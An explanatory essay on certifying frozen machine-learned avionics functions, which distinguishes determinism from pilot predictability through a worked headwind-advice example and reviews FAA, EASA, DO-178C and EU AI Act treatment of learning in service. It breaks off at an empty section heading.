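# Frozen Models, Deterministic Behaviour and Whether Pilots Can Anticipate Machine-Learned Avionics

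## Fixed, deterministic and predictable: three properties of trained flight software

Avionics are the electronic systems of an aircraft, such as the displays, the autopilot and the flight management computer. Engineers have traditionally written their software line by line from stated requirements. Manufacturers now also propose functions that a computer derives from data by machine learning. Regulators in the United States and Europe have so far been prepared to consider these functions only if they do not change once the aircraft is in service. An early example is the Recommended Cruise Level function from Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker. It suggests a cruising altitude, and the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains that the function uses a compact neural network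 in place of an algorithm that needs far more computing.

A pilot in that position would like to know beforehand what the function will suggest. Fixing the software before flight doesn't ensure that the pilot can know this, even if the same software gives the same answer in the same situation. The reasons are easier to see with some idea of what is inside such a function.

### Training and inference

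*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report by Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), describes an artificial neural network as nodes arranged in layers. Each connection between nodes has a weight that multiplies the number passing along it. Each node adds a constant, the bias, to the sum of the numbers it receives, then applies a fixed formula, the activation function, to produce the number it sends to the next layer. Here, "weights" includes the biases, since together they determine the output for a given input. A large network has thousands of weights, and people cannot interpret the individual numbers.

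In supervised learning, the kind that regulators have concentrated on, engineers collect examples of inputs paired with the correct outputs, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights until it roughly reproduces those outputs. For example, the smallest possible network, a single node with a single input, could take the headwind in knots and output a score for the benefit of descending to a lower level. One training example might pair a headwind of 50 knots with a correct score of 5. If the weight is 0.4 and the bias is −20, the output is 0.4 × 50 − 20 = 0, which is too low, so the algorithm raises the weight a little and goes on to the next example. After many passes through the data, the weight might settle at 0.5 with the bias still at −20, and 50 knots then gives 5. Larger networks learn in much the same way, using a loss function to measure the error and calculus to work out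 which way to move each weight. Engineers then test the trained network on examples that they kept out of the training.

Inference means running the finished network to compute an output, such as a score, from an input, such as a headwind, without changing any weights. For aircraft, training takes place on powerful computers on the ground, and inference on a modest processor on board. Between the two, engineers may remove unneeded nodes and write the learned weights into the program as constants. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that differences between the two environments can introduce subtle discrepancies, so somebody has to check that the function on the aircraft is still the one that training produced.

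A model frozen in this way can later be replaced. Agogino and colleagues describe the usual process, in which aircraft gather data in operation, engineers retrain the model on the ground, and a new static model replaces the old one. Each approved set of weights and code is a version. Learning in service would be different because the weights would change while the aircraft was operating.

The code on board is airborne software, whatever its origin. DO-178C, published in Europe as ED-12C, sets objectives for planning, developing, verifying and controlling such software. The US Federal Aviation Administration and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency accept it as one way, but not the only way, to comply with the airworthiness rules, in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) and *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using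 EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) respectively.

The amount of work the standard requires depends on the design assurance level, which engineers assign according to how severe the consequences of a failure could be. Level A applies where a failure could be catastrophic. Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle* explains that the number of objectives falls with each level down to E, which has none because a failure would not affect safety. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* matches the five levels to five classes of hazard: catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor and no safety effect. Collins's cruise function is level D because it only makes recommendations. The level determines how rigorous the development work must be, but it does not measure how easily a pilot can anticipate the output, and a level A function may well be harder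 to anticipate than a level D one.

### Four separate properties

People who say that software "always does the same thing" can mean several things, four of which matter here. The model may be frozen, meaning that its weights stay fixed during service. The function may be deterministic, meaning that it gives the same output for the same input and internal state, within the required time. It may be predictable, which in a cockpit means that a trained pilot can say beforehand what it will do, from what the pilot can see. The fourth meaning is behavioural stability, the degree to which a new version gives the same outputs as the old one for the same inputs.

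The FAA refers to "fixed and deterministic algorithms", and a well-built avionics product is both, but a system can have either property without the other. A frozen model is not deterministic if it draws random numbers while it runs, or if its processor adds rounded numbers in an order that varies from run to run. Freezing the weights prevents neither, so the designer has to exclude both deliberately. A system that keeps learning in flight can still be deterministic, provided that its weights count as part of its internal state. If it starts twice from the same weights and receives the same flight data, it will produce the same outputs and finish with the same new weights. A pilot who flies it on Monday and again on Tuesday may still find that it responds differently, because Monday's flight changed its weights.

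Predictability, unlike the other two properties, depends on a person as well as on the machine. US law requires it for transport aeroplanes. Under section 25.1302, reproduced in eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, the "operationally-relevant behavior" of equipment that pilots use must be "predictable and unambiguous". The European text, on EASA's page *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, uses the same words. FAA's guidance on compliance, *AC 25.1302-1* (2013), explains that the crew should have enough information to know what the system will do under foreseeable circumstances, whether in response to their own action or to a change in the situation. It adds that pilots need to know how to use a system and what its limits are, but not its internal logic, such as the computer code. The requirement does not cover equipment that runs with little or no human involvement,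 such as engine controls and yaw dampers.

The FAA's example is an ordinary autopilot. When a pilot selects a mode, the autopilot's response can depend on which mode is already active. A pilot who has lost track of the active mode therefore cannot predict what the selection will do, even though the autopilot is deterministic and has not changed since it left the factory.

A trained network can surprise engineers too. Cofer (2023) reported an analysis of a collision-avoidance neural network using Marabou, a program that checks mathematically whether a network has a given property. As its developers expected, the network always turned away from the intruder when the two aircraft were flying in the same direction and less than 2,750 metres apart. But it did not turn away when an intruder was incoming and at the minimum distance. Determinism makes such a fault repeatable, which helps engineers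 find it but doesn't help pilots anticipate it if they have never seen it.

Bezzecchi and colleagues insist that the outputs of trained models are "neither random nor unpredictable", since they are statistically consistent with the training data, and that a model will respond consistently to similar inputs. This is a fair answer to the popular idea that neural networks behave erratically. However, it concerns what an engineer can say about outputs in aggregate, while a pilot has to anticipate the next output. The claim about similar inputs also fails where a function switches from one answer to another.

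### A headwind of 40 knots

Suppose that the one-node network goes into service with its weight of 0.5 and its bias of −20. It computes 0.5 × headwind − 20 and advises descent when the result is above zero, that is, when the headwind is above 40 knots. (This is an invented function, far simpler than Collins's.)

On one flight the headwind is 39.6 knots, the function returns −0.2, and no advice appears. On the next flight the headwind is 40.4 knots, the function returns +0.2, and the advice is to descend. The wind display rounds to whole knots, so it shows 40 both times. The weights are the same on both flights, and the function would always return the same results for the same inputs. But the two situations look identical to the pilot, who could not have predicted when the advice would appear.

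Machine learning does not cause this, since hand-written code with the same formula would do exactly the same. Better training would not help either, because a function that gives two kinds of advice has to switch between them somewhere. Agogino and colleagues allow for this in their definition of robustness, which says that a classifier's output should stay the same under small disturbances of the input everywhere except at its decision boundaries, where the output is supposed to change.

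Little fuel is at stake either, since with a score of −0.2 or +0.2 it hardly matters whether the aircraft descends. I think the example is still important, at least for functions where the boundary separates a left turn from a right turn. Even with cruise advice, a pilot who gets different answers in what looks like the same situation may conclude that the function is erratic and stop using it.

Displaying wind to a tenth of a knot would distinguish 39.6 from 40.4 and shrink the ambiguous band from a full knot to a tenth of one. The rule requires information "at a resolution and precision appropriate to the task", but the FAA also cautions that excessive resolution can make a display hard to read, and few pilots would want their winds in decimals. The designer could instead feed the function the rounded figure that the pilot sees. A display of 40 would then always give a score of exactly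 zero and no advice, and 41 would always give advice to descend. Another common method is to make the advice appear at 42 knots and disappear only at 38, which stops it from flickering in a gusty wind. However, this adds an internal state, because the advice at 40 knots then depends on whether the wind has been rising or falling, which the pilot also has to know.

All of these work tolerably well for one input. A realistic function might take the aircraft's weight, the temperature and the winds at several levels, and its boundary would be a surface in many dimensions whose shape no engineer chose. Showing the pilot every input to full precision would remove the hidden differences, but the pilot still couldn't calculate the output.

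In *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction*, Degani and Heymann formalized this concern for autopilots by asking whether the pilot's information about the machine, together with its display, allows the pilot to perform the task reliably. In *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000) framed the question as whether a display is correct. If the task includes anticipating the advice, the display of wind in whole knots fails that test at 40 knots and passes it at 35 or 45.

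If the manufacturer retrains the function on another year of flights and the bias comes out at −21 instead of −20, the changeover moves from 40 knots to 42.

| Actual headwind (knots) | Display | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 39.6 | 40 | −0.2, no advice | −1.2, no advice |
| 40.4 | 40 | +0.2, descend | −0.8, no advice |
| 41.6 | 42 | +0.8, descend | −0.2, no advice |
| 42.4 | 42 | +1.2, descend | +0.2, descend |

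Both versions are frozen and deterministic, but they disagree between 40 and 42 knots. A pilot who had worked out that the advice comes on at about 40 knots will now be wrong in that range. The ambiguous reading has also moved from 40 to 42 knots. If the new version had reproduced the old one exactly, the pilot's rule of thumb would still work, but the reading at 40 knots would still be ambiguous. Keeping behaviour the same between versions preserves existing predictability without adding any.

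### Where pilots' expectations come from

A pilot can learn a rule of thumb like "descend above 40" by being taught it, reading it in a manual, or watching the function often enough. The FAA treats design, training and procedures as complementary, and section 25.1302 assumes the crew is trained on the equipment. But the FAA also warns against relying too heavily on training. Regulators used to accept designs known to make errors more likely, on the argument that training would compensate, and the FAA now considers this often inappropriate.

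Air Facts Journal's *On automation and airmanship* (2020) quotes a 2014 Flight Safety Foundation report as saying that many pilots poorly understand aspects of their autoflight modes, in part because training emphasizes pressing the right buttons over accurate mental models. A mental model is the pilot's working picture of how the system behaves. The Foundation claims that a pilot with an accurate one can predict what the aircraft will do next in a given mode.

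Manuals raise the same problem as displays. In *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, Heymann and Degani count user manuals and training material as part of the information a user has about a machine, and propose a formal procedure for generating both the interface and the manual. A manual for the headwind function could help pilots considerably by stating that advice to descend begins at about 40 knots and may or may not appear at a reading of 40, although this would be true of only one version of the function.

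Pilots accumulate experience slowly. Hutchins, of the University of California San Diego, studied how 15 pilots' understanding of the Airbus A320's automation developed as they moved to it from older types. He interviewed them in the first days of training, in their first months on the line, and after about a year and 18 months, by which time seven remained. The sample was small, and the interviews relied partly on the pilots' recall of their last flight. But the work revealed what looked like a critical need for better conceptual understanding of the most complex modes, and UC San Diego researchers later worked with the airline and Airbus to redesign the computer-based lesson on the A320's managed descent mode. They also describe knowledge of a new aeroplane as something that a community of pilots generates and maintains, so much of what a pilot expects may come from colleagues.

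Freezing and determinism help pilots learn how the software behaves. A lesson, a line in a manual or a colleague's tip can stay true only if the function doesn't change, and pilots can learn a pattern from experience only if the pattern is steady. How much this helps in practice is an empirical question.

### Questions for the evidence

Do regulators require fixed weights for the pilot's sake, or because they have no settled way to approve software that keeps changing? Can a trained network be as repeatable as conventional flight software has to be? Researchers have flown controllers that changed during a flight or between flights. What did their pilots notice, and could they cope?

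The headwind function changed its advice across a band of two knots. For real models, we would want to know how many individual answers change after retraining when the average accuracy barely moves, and whether those changes affect answers that users had come to rely on. Airliners have received software changes for decades, so there is a record of what manufacturers told pilots about those changes and what happened when they told pilots too little. Experiments can show whether people learn where a system goes wrong and how an update affects that knowledge.

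The hardest question is whether a pilot is still owed an explanation of how a function reaches its results when the function behaves the same from version to version.

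## Why aviation guidance excludes learning in service

The hypothetical headwind function changed only when its manufacturer installed a new version. A function could instead keep training in the aircraft and correct its own bias after every flight. American and European guidance has so far not covered such functions, although no law forbids them. The main documents, a roadmap, a concept paper and a draft industry standard, deal mainly with models that stop learning before they enter service. A manufacturer whose function keeps learning therefore has no method to follow and would have to work out with the regulator how to show that the function is safe.

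### The FAA: learned and learning systems

In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA calls frozen models "learned" AI and models that keep changing in service "learning" AI. It chose these terms over "offline" and "online" because readers might take "online" to mean connected to the Internet. The FAA adds in a footnote that the characteristic that matters for safety is whether the designer directly controls the algorithm.

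Once the designer has assured the safety of a learned system and the FAA has accepted it, the aircraft's continued operational safety programme can cover it like any other equipment. That programme deals with problems found in service. The designer may release retrained versions, but must assure the safety of each one. The FAA acknowledges that this limits how often a manufacturer can update a system, and it wants future methods to include strategies for assuring revisions in proportion to the risk.

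The FAA says "it is not possible to qualify each version" of a learning system, so the assurance would have to address the learning itself. If 100 aircraft each flew four times a day and updated their weights after every flight, they would produce 400 new versions daily. The FAA is also concerned that a system could adapt in a way that degrades its performance, or learn something that is inaccurate or true only of the conditions in which it was flying. It suggests that such systems may need new regulations, for example to require active monitoring or recurrent certification.

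The FAA gives lower priority to work on systems that learn in service. It expected methods for these systems to remain at the earliest stage of research for more than three years, whereas regulators might harmonize methods for highly critical systems whose models are frozen before service within three to five years.

### EASA and the industry standard

Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers offline learning "where the model is 'frozen' at the time of approval" and excludes online learning. EASA states this exclusion in a short list of limitations and gives no reason there. The list also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. This is a separate exclusion, since a developer could do all the training in a simulator and freeze the model before approval.

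EASA does explain its limits on criticality. For supervised learning, it will initially accept only applications whose machine-learned parts contain nothing at design assurance level A or B. For unsupervised learning, where the training examples come without correct answers, it will accept only level D. It set these limits because there is little operational experience with the guidance and there are no accepted ways yet to meet some of the most demanding objectives. Both reasons would apply at least as strongly to a model that kept learning in service.

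Formal rules are following slowly. In November 2025 EASA published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves other techniques for later. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to add this generic framework to the rules for each part of aviation. According to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026), by 10 September 2026 EASA had published neither the second proposal nor its responses to comments on the first, for which the comment period had closed in March.

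The second proposal may matter more to pilots. In its terms of reference, EASA lists the regulations it expects the work to affect, including the aircrew regulation, which governs pilot licensing and training, as well as all related certification specifications.

EASA (2026) opened a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper for comment from June to August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works from explicit rules and knowledge) and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. EASA's announced additions do not include online learning.

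Industry is writing its own standard through a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which both publish technical standards for aviation. The standard is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, describes the seventh draft. The first issue covers only "non-adaptive" machine learning in supervised mode, up to level C. If the hazard assessment for a function calls for a higher level, the manufacturer can't use the standard for that function. Human factors and information security are out of scope.

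The committee says it admits only offline learning because this "limits risk by preventing online learning". This is nearly circular, since it doesn't identify the risk. More informatively, the committee says elsewhere in the presentation that a deployed model is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A model that is still changing would not stay in either category for long.

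After SAE's first ballot, the committee had about 1,800 comments to address, and in August 2025 it hoped to publish in June 2026. In October 2026 the web page of EUROCAE's working group, *Artificial Intelligence*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate report on human factors was also in draft, with the same target date. The page describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", which is hard to reconcile with the FAA's "fixed and deterministic algorithms". The description fits training, which often involves random choices, better than a finished model.

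### How the EU AI Act reaches aircraft

European rule-writers must also take account of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems, set out in Chapter III, Section 2, do not apply directly to aircraft. Instead, Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation, the law under which EASA works. Under the amendment, the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it adopts detailed rules on AI safety components in airworthiness, air traffic management or unmanned aircraft. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the requirements. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) added that regulators must apply the Act consistently with aviation's own safety rules and certification processes.

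Article 15(4), which is part of Section 2, doesn't ban high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale or into service. It requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take suitable measures against such feedback loops.

The headwind function could easily develop a loop like this. Suppose it learned from fuel records, and a run of unusual flights lowered its changeover point from 40 knots to 30. If pilots always followed its advice, none of them would stay at the higher level in winds between 30 and 40 knots. The function would then have no data showing that staying there would have been better, so it could not correct itself.

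The Act therefore provides for systems that aviation guidance excludes. The two are compatible, because a legal requirement for systems that keep learning does not oblige EASA to have a method for approving them. But nobody can cite the Act as the source of the frozen-model condition.

### The argument for fixed weights

None of these documents sets out the full argument against learning in service, but it can be put together from what the regulators and the committee have written.

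An authority approves a defined configuration, meaning specific code and weights on a specific kind of processor. EASA includes configuration control in its description of AI assurance. If the software adjusts its weights during a flight, its configuration is no longer the one the authority approved.

The test evidence also applies only to the old configuration. Suppose engineers tested the headwind function at 41 knots and confirmed that it advised descent. If the bias has since moved from −20 to −21, the function no longer advises descent at 41 knots, and the test report no longer describes the function on the aircraft. Engineers who change one line of conventional code can often work out which tests to repeat, but when thousands of weights have all moved slightly, they may have to repeat every test.

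Aircraft that learn separately will also come to behave differently. Suppose two aircraft start with a bias of −20. After each flight, the function calculates from the fuel records what the bias should have been and moves a tenth of the way towards it. The first aircraft flies routes on which the best value is −21, and the second flies routes on which it is −19. After ten flights their biases are about −20.65 and −19.35, so the first aircraft advises descent above 41.3 knots and the second above 38.7. In a 40-knot headwind, a pilot who flies both will get opposite advice from functions that were identical two weeks earlier.

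Learning in service would also complicate accountability. The FAA says that aviation regulation relies on designers to take responsibility for their designs, and that responsibility shifts from the operator to the designer as automation takes over tasks. It holds the designer and the maintainer accountable, and rejects the idea that the AI itself could be. But a designer can hardly vouch for weights that did not exist when the product was delivered. Those weights would depend partly on the routes the airline chose to fly, although the airline is not the designer.

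All this makes a good case that existing approval methods can't accommodate learning in service, but a weaker case that such learning is unsafe. The FAA's warning about degraded performance is plausible, but the roadmap cites no accident, test or measurement to support it. Such documents are good evidence of what regulators demand, but they can't establish whether meeting those demands makes flying safer or the equipment easier for pilots to anticipate.

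Some steps in the argument can also be answered. A manufacturer could keep its fleet uniform by pooling the data from all its aircraft and sending each of them the same new weights every night. Aviation already accepts some frequent updates, since airlines load new navigation data into flight management computers every 28 days without having the computers approved again. However, people prepare and check that data on the ground before any aircraft uses it, and learning in flight would omit this check.

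The hardest obstacle to learning in service is that safety evidence applies only to a particular configuration, and learning changes the weights. Engineers would have to show that the system is safe with every set of weights the learning could produce, or make its safety independent of the weights.

### Limiting a learning function with a monitor

A run-time monitor would make safety independent of the weights. The monitor is a separate, simpler program that checks a function's outputs as they appear, and blocks them or switches to a backup if they go outside set limits. The learning function can then change freely, because the safety case depends on the monitor and the backup, which stay fixed. For the headwind function, a monitor could suppress any advice to descend when the headwind is below 35 knots and always give that advice when it is above 45. Engineers could verify those two limits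 from a few lines of code.

The FAA lists run-time assurance as a research topic, and discusses it for learned systems rather than systems that keep learning in service. It wants researchers to establish whether the monitor's model of acceptable behaviour is right, and how confident anyone can be in the backup. It also asks why a backup that can guarantee safe performance should not be the primary system. The usual answer is that the backup is safe but less efficient. For example, a backup that advised descent only above 45 knots would rarely give bad advice, but it would miss many chances to save fuel.

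The monitor's model of acceptable behaviour is a more serious difficulty. Headwind is a single measured number, so it is easy to set limits on it. If a network identifies runways in camera images, a monitor can check that the reported runway is roughly where the map shows it, but cannot check whether an aircraft is standing on the runway. A program that could do this reliably would also have to interpret images, and engineers would have to assure that program too.

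Even a perfect monitor helps pilots less than it helps the people who approve the equipment. With limits of 35 and 45 knots, the pilot knows what the function will do outside that range, but inside it the changeover point could be anywhere and could have moved since the last flight. The function's behaviour is therefore ambiguous over ten knots, rather than at the one displayed reading where a frozen function was ambiguous. Bringing the limits closer together would leave the function less room to learn, and almost none if they were one knot apart. A switch to the backup would also give the pilot another mode to recognize.

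How much this matters depends on the function. A pilot can tolerate ten knots of uncertainty in advice about fuel. If a function chooses between a left and a right turn, the pilot will want to know which one is coming, even if both are within safe limits.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles changing software in medical devices differently. Since a change in the law in 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The plan describes the intended modifications and how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and it assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new application for each.

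A plan for the headwind function might allow retraining on each new year of flights, provided that the changeover point stays between 38 and 42 knots and the new version saves at least as much fuel on a fixed set of test flights. The approval would then cover a range of configurations and a way of choosing among them. The manufacturer would still test every version before release and be responsible for it, but the regulator would no longer review each version separately.

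This approach works well for frequent retraining on the ground, which the FAA describes as both an opportunity and a challenge, but much less well for learning in flight. With 400 new versions a day, the aircraft would have to run the planned tests itself and reject any weights that failed. That may be feasible for a one-node network, but for a large one the aircraft would have to carry the test data and much of the test laboratory.

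The AI Act contains a similar arrangement. Under Article 43(4), changes to a learning system do not count as a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment, if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the initial assessment. But Article 43 is in Section 5 of Chapter III, and Article 108 directs the Commission only to Section 2 when it writes aviation rules. Section 2 includes Article 13, which requires the instructions for use to describe any changes determined in advance. So the Commission must take into account the duty to disclose planned changes, but not the provision that makes them easier to approve. EASA could still propose an equivalent to Article 43(4).

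Advance approval could benefit pilots if the plan limited how far the behaviour may move. Their manual could then say that advice to descend begins somewhere between 38 and 42 knots in every version. But a plan might set conditions only on average accuracy or fuel saved, which would let the changeover point move as far as those averages permitted. Easier approval would probably also mean more updates for pilots to keep up with.

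### Whether the pilot is among the reasons

The regulators and the committee state only assurance reasons for excluding learning in service. The FAA comes closest to mentioning pilots at the end of its discussion of learned and learning systems, where it says the distinction is important for assurance strategies and for "educating users on the expected modes, operation, and malfunction of the automation". Educating users is a reason to distinguish the two kinds of system, but the FAA does not present it as a reason to exclude one of them.

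But the step from one to the other is short, because an instructor can't teach the expected behaviour of a function that may have changed before the student next flies with it. Elsewhere in the roadmap, the FAA says that experience with complex automation has shown how important it is for pilots to have a solid understanding of its modes, operation and malfunctions. It uses this point to argue against describing AI as if it were human, which could lead pilots to expect human kinds of failure. The two remarks could be combined to argue for fixed weights on the pilot's behalf, but the FAA doesn't make that argument.

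EASA's concept paper lists what people who work with an AI system in operation, such as flight crews and air traffic controllers, need from an explanation. One item is help in anticipating the system's behaviour. EASA thus presents anticipation as a benefit of explanation and doesn't connect it with freezing the model.

How the work is organized may explain some of this. The FAA wants human-automation integration treated as a human factors issue, not an AI issue, unless AI introduces risks that other automation might not. The SAE and EUROCAE committee has left human factors to a separate report. As a result, the people who decide whether weights may change are mostly not writing about pilots. Learning in service looks like a good candidate for the FAA's exception, because pilots have little experience of automation that changes from one flight to the next.

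Section 25.1302 would have supported a stronger argument on the pilot's behalf, because it already requires the operationally relevant behaviour of crew equipment to be predictable and unambiguous. It makes no exception for software that learns. An applicant would have to show that crews could predict the function's behaviour on the day of approval, and explain why they still could after it had spent several years learning on different routes. The FAA's roadmap cites the part of the regulations that contains this section, but only for the requirement that equipment perform its intended function without introducing an unacceptable hazard.

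## What DO-178C expects, and how a trained network compares

The argument for fixed weights always depends on test evidence, which is useful only if software that passed a test on the ground behaves the same way in the air. DO-178C, the standard that most avionics software follows, relies on this consistency throughout but rarely requires it explicitly.

### Where the standard requires determinism and where it assumes it

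DO-178C centres on requirements-based testing. An engineer takes a requirement, for example that the autopilot must disconnect within 0.2 seconds of a button press, chooses inputs, writes down the expected result and runs the software. The standard leaves implicit that a second run must give the same result, because a test that passed once and then failed would not show that the software meets the requirement. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe deterministic testing as an assumption underlying DO-178C and its companion standards.

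Several other parts of the standard depend on the same assumption. From level C upwards, engineers review the worst-case execution time, the longest a piece of code can take to finish. They also analyse data and control coupling, which is how one component depends on another for its data or for when it runs. If they miss a coupling, the output depends on something the tester did not control. Where several programs share a computer, partitioning has to stop one from overwriting another's memory or using up its processor time.

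DO-178C also covers parameter data, which are files of values that change what the software does without changing its executable code. A network's weights could be stored in such a file. Under the standard, engineers may verify the file separately from the code only if they meet certain conditions, one of which is that they can verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. This is manageable for a table of fuel tank sizes. But nearly all of a neural network's behaviour results from its weights, so engineers would normally have to test the weights and the code together.

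Explicit requirements for determinism are harder to find. The previous edition, DO-178B, allowed only deterministic software tools to be qualified. Qualification lets engineers rely on a tool's output without checking it. The clearest current requirement is in the FAA's advisory circular AC 20-193, *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024).

A multicore processor runs several programs at once on separate cores, which share memory and internal connections. If two cores try to use the same memory at once, one has to wait, so a program that takes 5 milliseconds on its own might take 8 when another core is busy. The FAA calls the routes by which this happens interference channels, and expects applicants to find them and verify that they have dealt with them. The FAA assumes that each program stays on the core it received at start-up. Applicants who want to use features its guidance doesn't cover,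 such as moving programs between cores, must explain how "determinism is still guaranteed". EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors (MCPs)* (2022) likewise warns that interference could make safety-critical software behave non-deterministically.

The circular takes its definition of determinism from DO-297, the guidance for computers that host several aircraft functions. A deterministic system produces "a predictable outcome generally based on the preceding operations and data", repeatably and within a specific time. A pilot may still be unable to predict that outcome, because pilots mostly don't know the preceding operations and data, as an engineer with a test bench does.

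The FAA's circular does not apply if everything on the processor is level D or E, the least critical levels. Otherwise, the analysis it asks for can be very demanding. *Adoption of Multicore Platforms in VTOL Avionics Systems*, by Aventini, Degot and colleagues, describes demonstrating determinism on current commercial multicore processors as highly complex, partly because the chips have undocumented features. *Determining Worst-Case Execution Time Bounds for Multi-core Processors* explains that even on one core, the time an instruction takes depends on what the processor was doing before.

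### The debate over the word

Researchers studying how to certify adaptive systems, which change their behaviour in operation, had to decide what "deterministic" ruled out. Rushby noted in *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems* that DO-178B "lays great stress on determinism and predictability". Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* that certification depends on completely specifying and verifying correct behaviour before operation.

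Their formulation requires more than determinism. A program can always produce the same output for the same input even if nobody has specified what it should do in many of the situations it will encounter. This is often true of trained networks.

The FAA also funded *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study by NASA and Honeywell that set out to compare adaptive systems with deterministic ones, as if these were opposites. The study defines a deterministic system as one whose future states involve no randomness, but acknowledges that every physical system has some, such as sensor noise. It also discusses programs with several threads, which are sequences of instructions that run side by side. The threads interleave differently on each run, so the exact timing of a given calculation varies. Such a program can still count as deterministic if its design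 ensures that everything finishes before the deadline and the variation doesn't noticeably affect the result.

Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that an adaptive system's output could be deterministic or not, depending on where and how it uses feedback, and they stopped using the word "deterministic". Instead, they asked whether engineers sufficiently understood the effect of the adaptation and could predict and verify it. This was probably the better question. They observed that nobody can predict an adaptive system's performance without knowing its learning history, and this is true whether or not the system is deterministic.

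Slides from NASA use "non-determinism" even more broadly. According to the slides, an adaptive controller can in theory be deterministic, for instance if its designers choose the starting weights in advance, but they also quote a 2016 roadmap that lists atmospheric turbulence among the sources of non-determinism. By that definition no autopilot is deterministic, because they all fly through turbulence. It seems more useful to treat turbulence as an input and use "deterministic" to describe how the software responds to it. However, the pilot feels the turbulence and the response together and can't easily separate them.

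### How long a network takes to run

In a feedforward network, numbers pass in one direction, from the input layer to the output layer. The program multiplies, adds and applies the activation function the same number of times for every input.

For example, the networks that researchers trained for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each have five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 nodes, and five outputs. The first hidden layer needs 5 × 50 = 250 multiplications, the next five need 50 × 50 = 2,500 each, and the output layer needs 50 × 5 = 250. The total is 13,000, whatever the input. If each multiplication and the addition that follows it together take at most 20 nanoseconds on a given processor, including the time to fetch the weight from memory, all 13,000 take at most 0.26 milliseconds. A conventional program that searches for the best route might finish after ten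 steps or ten thousand, so its worst-case running time can be much harder to establish.

However, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) warn in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* that a recurrent network, which feeds some of its results back into itself, may be unsuitable for a task with a hard time limit if its number of outputs varies. Size is a bigger problem. They estimate that a network that detects objects in six 12-megapixel images a second needs about 10 trillion operations a second and 100 million parameters.

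Ordinary processors that come with certification evidence are too slow for this. Graphics processors are fast enough, but their makers treat how the chips schedule work as a trade secret. The chips may also change speed with temperature, and two chips of the same model may differ in timing because the factory disabled different faulty regions. Daedalean, the Swiss company that wrote the report with EASA, therefore prefers chips whose logic it can configure itself.

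### Why structural coverage and traceability stop working

A small feedforward network can meet DO-178C's expectations about timing and repeatability at least as easily as conventional code, but it does much worse on two other requirements.

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the requirements-based tests have exercised. Level C requires the tests to reach every statement, and levels B and A require more. If a conventional program contains a branch for temperatures below −60 °C that no test enters, the engineers have to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the branch is unnecessary.

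A network's code is mostly a loop that multiplies and adds, and any input runs all of it, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. The network's behaviour at −60 °C is spread over thousands of weights, with no separate branch that a test could miss. Full coverage therefore does not show whether anyone has tested the network at that temperature.

Traceability means linking each piece of code to the requirement it serves. Engineers can do this for the loop, but they can't say which requirement the 4,000th weight serves. Agogino and colleagues add that the usual measures of a model's performance are also hard to relate to safety objectives. An average error of 2% on the test data may be harmless, or the errors may all fall in the one situation where they matter.

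Regulators and researchers are looking for substitutes. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has told industry that it wants evidence about the finished model itself, including its expected error, how completely the data cover the valid inputs, and its sensitivity, meaning how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Sensitivity is probably the most relevant to pilots, who would want to know where a small change in conditions causes a large change in the system's advice.

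Another approach uses three "overarching properties" called intent, correctness and innocuity. The developer must argue that the defined behaviour is what people need, that the product behaves as defined, and that anything else it does causes no unacceptable harm. Innocuity serves some of the purpose of structural coverage, because it concerns behaviour that nobody required. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to an imaginary system in which a network estimates from camera images how far an aircraft has strayed from the runway centreline after touchdown. The paper assumes level A to make the exercise rigorous. It shows how such an argument might be structured, but no authority has approved a system on that basis.

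The loss of traceability affects pilots too. A technical writer can describe a conventional function for pilots from its requirements, which list the conditions for each behaviour. If the behaviour came from data, that list may not exist, and the writer would have to find the conditions by experiment.

### When the order of addition matters

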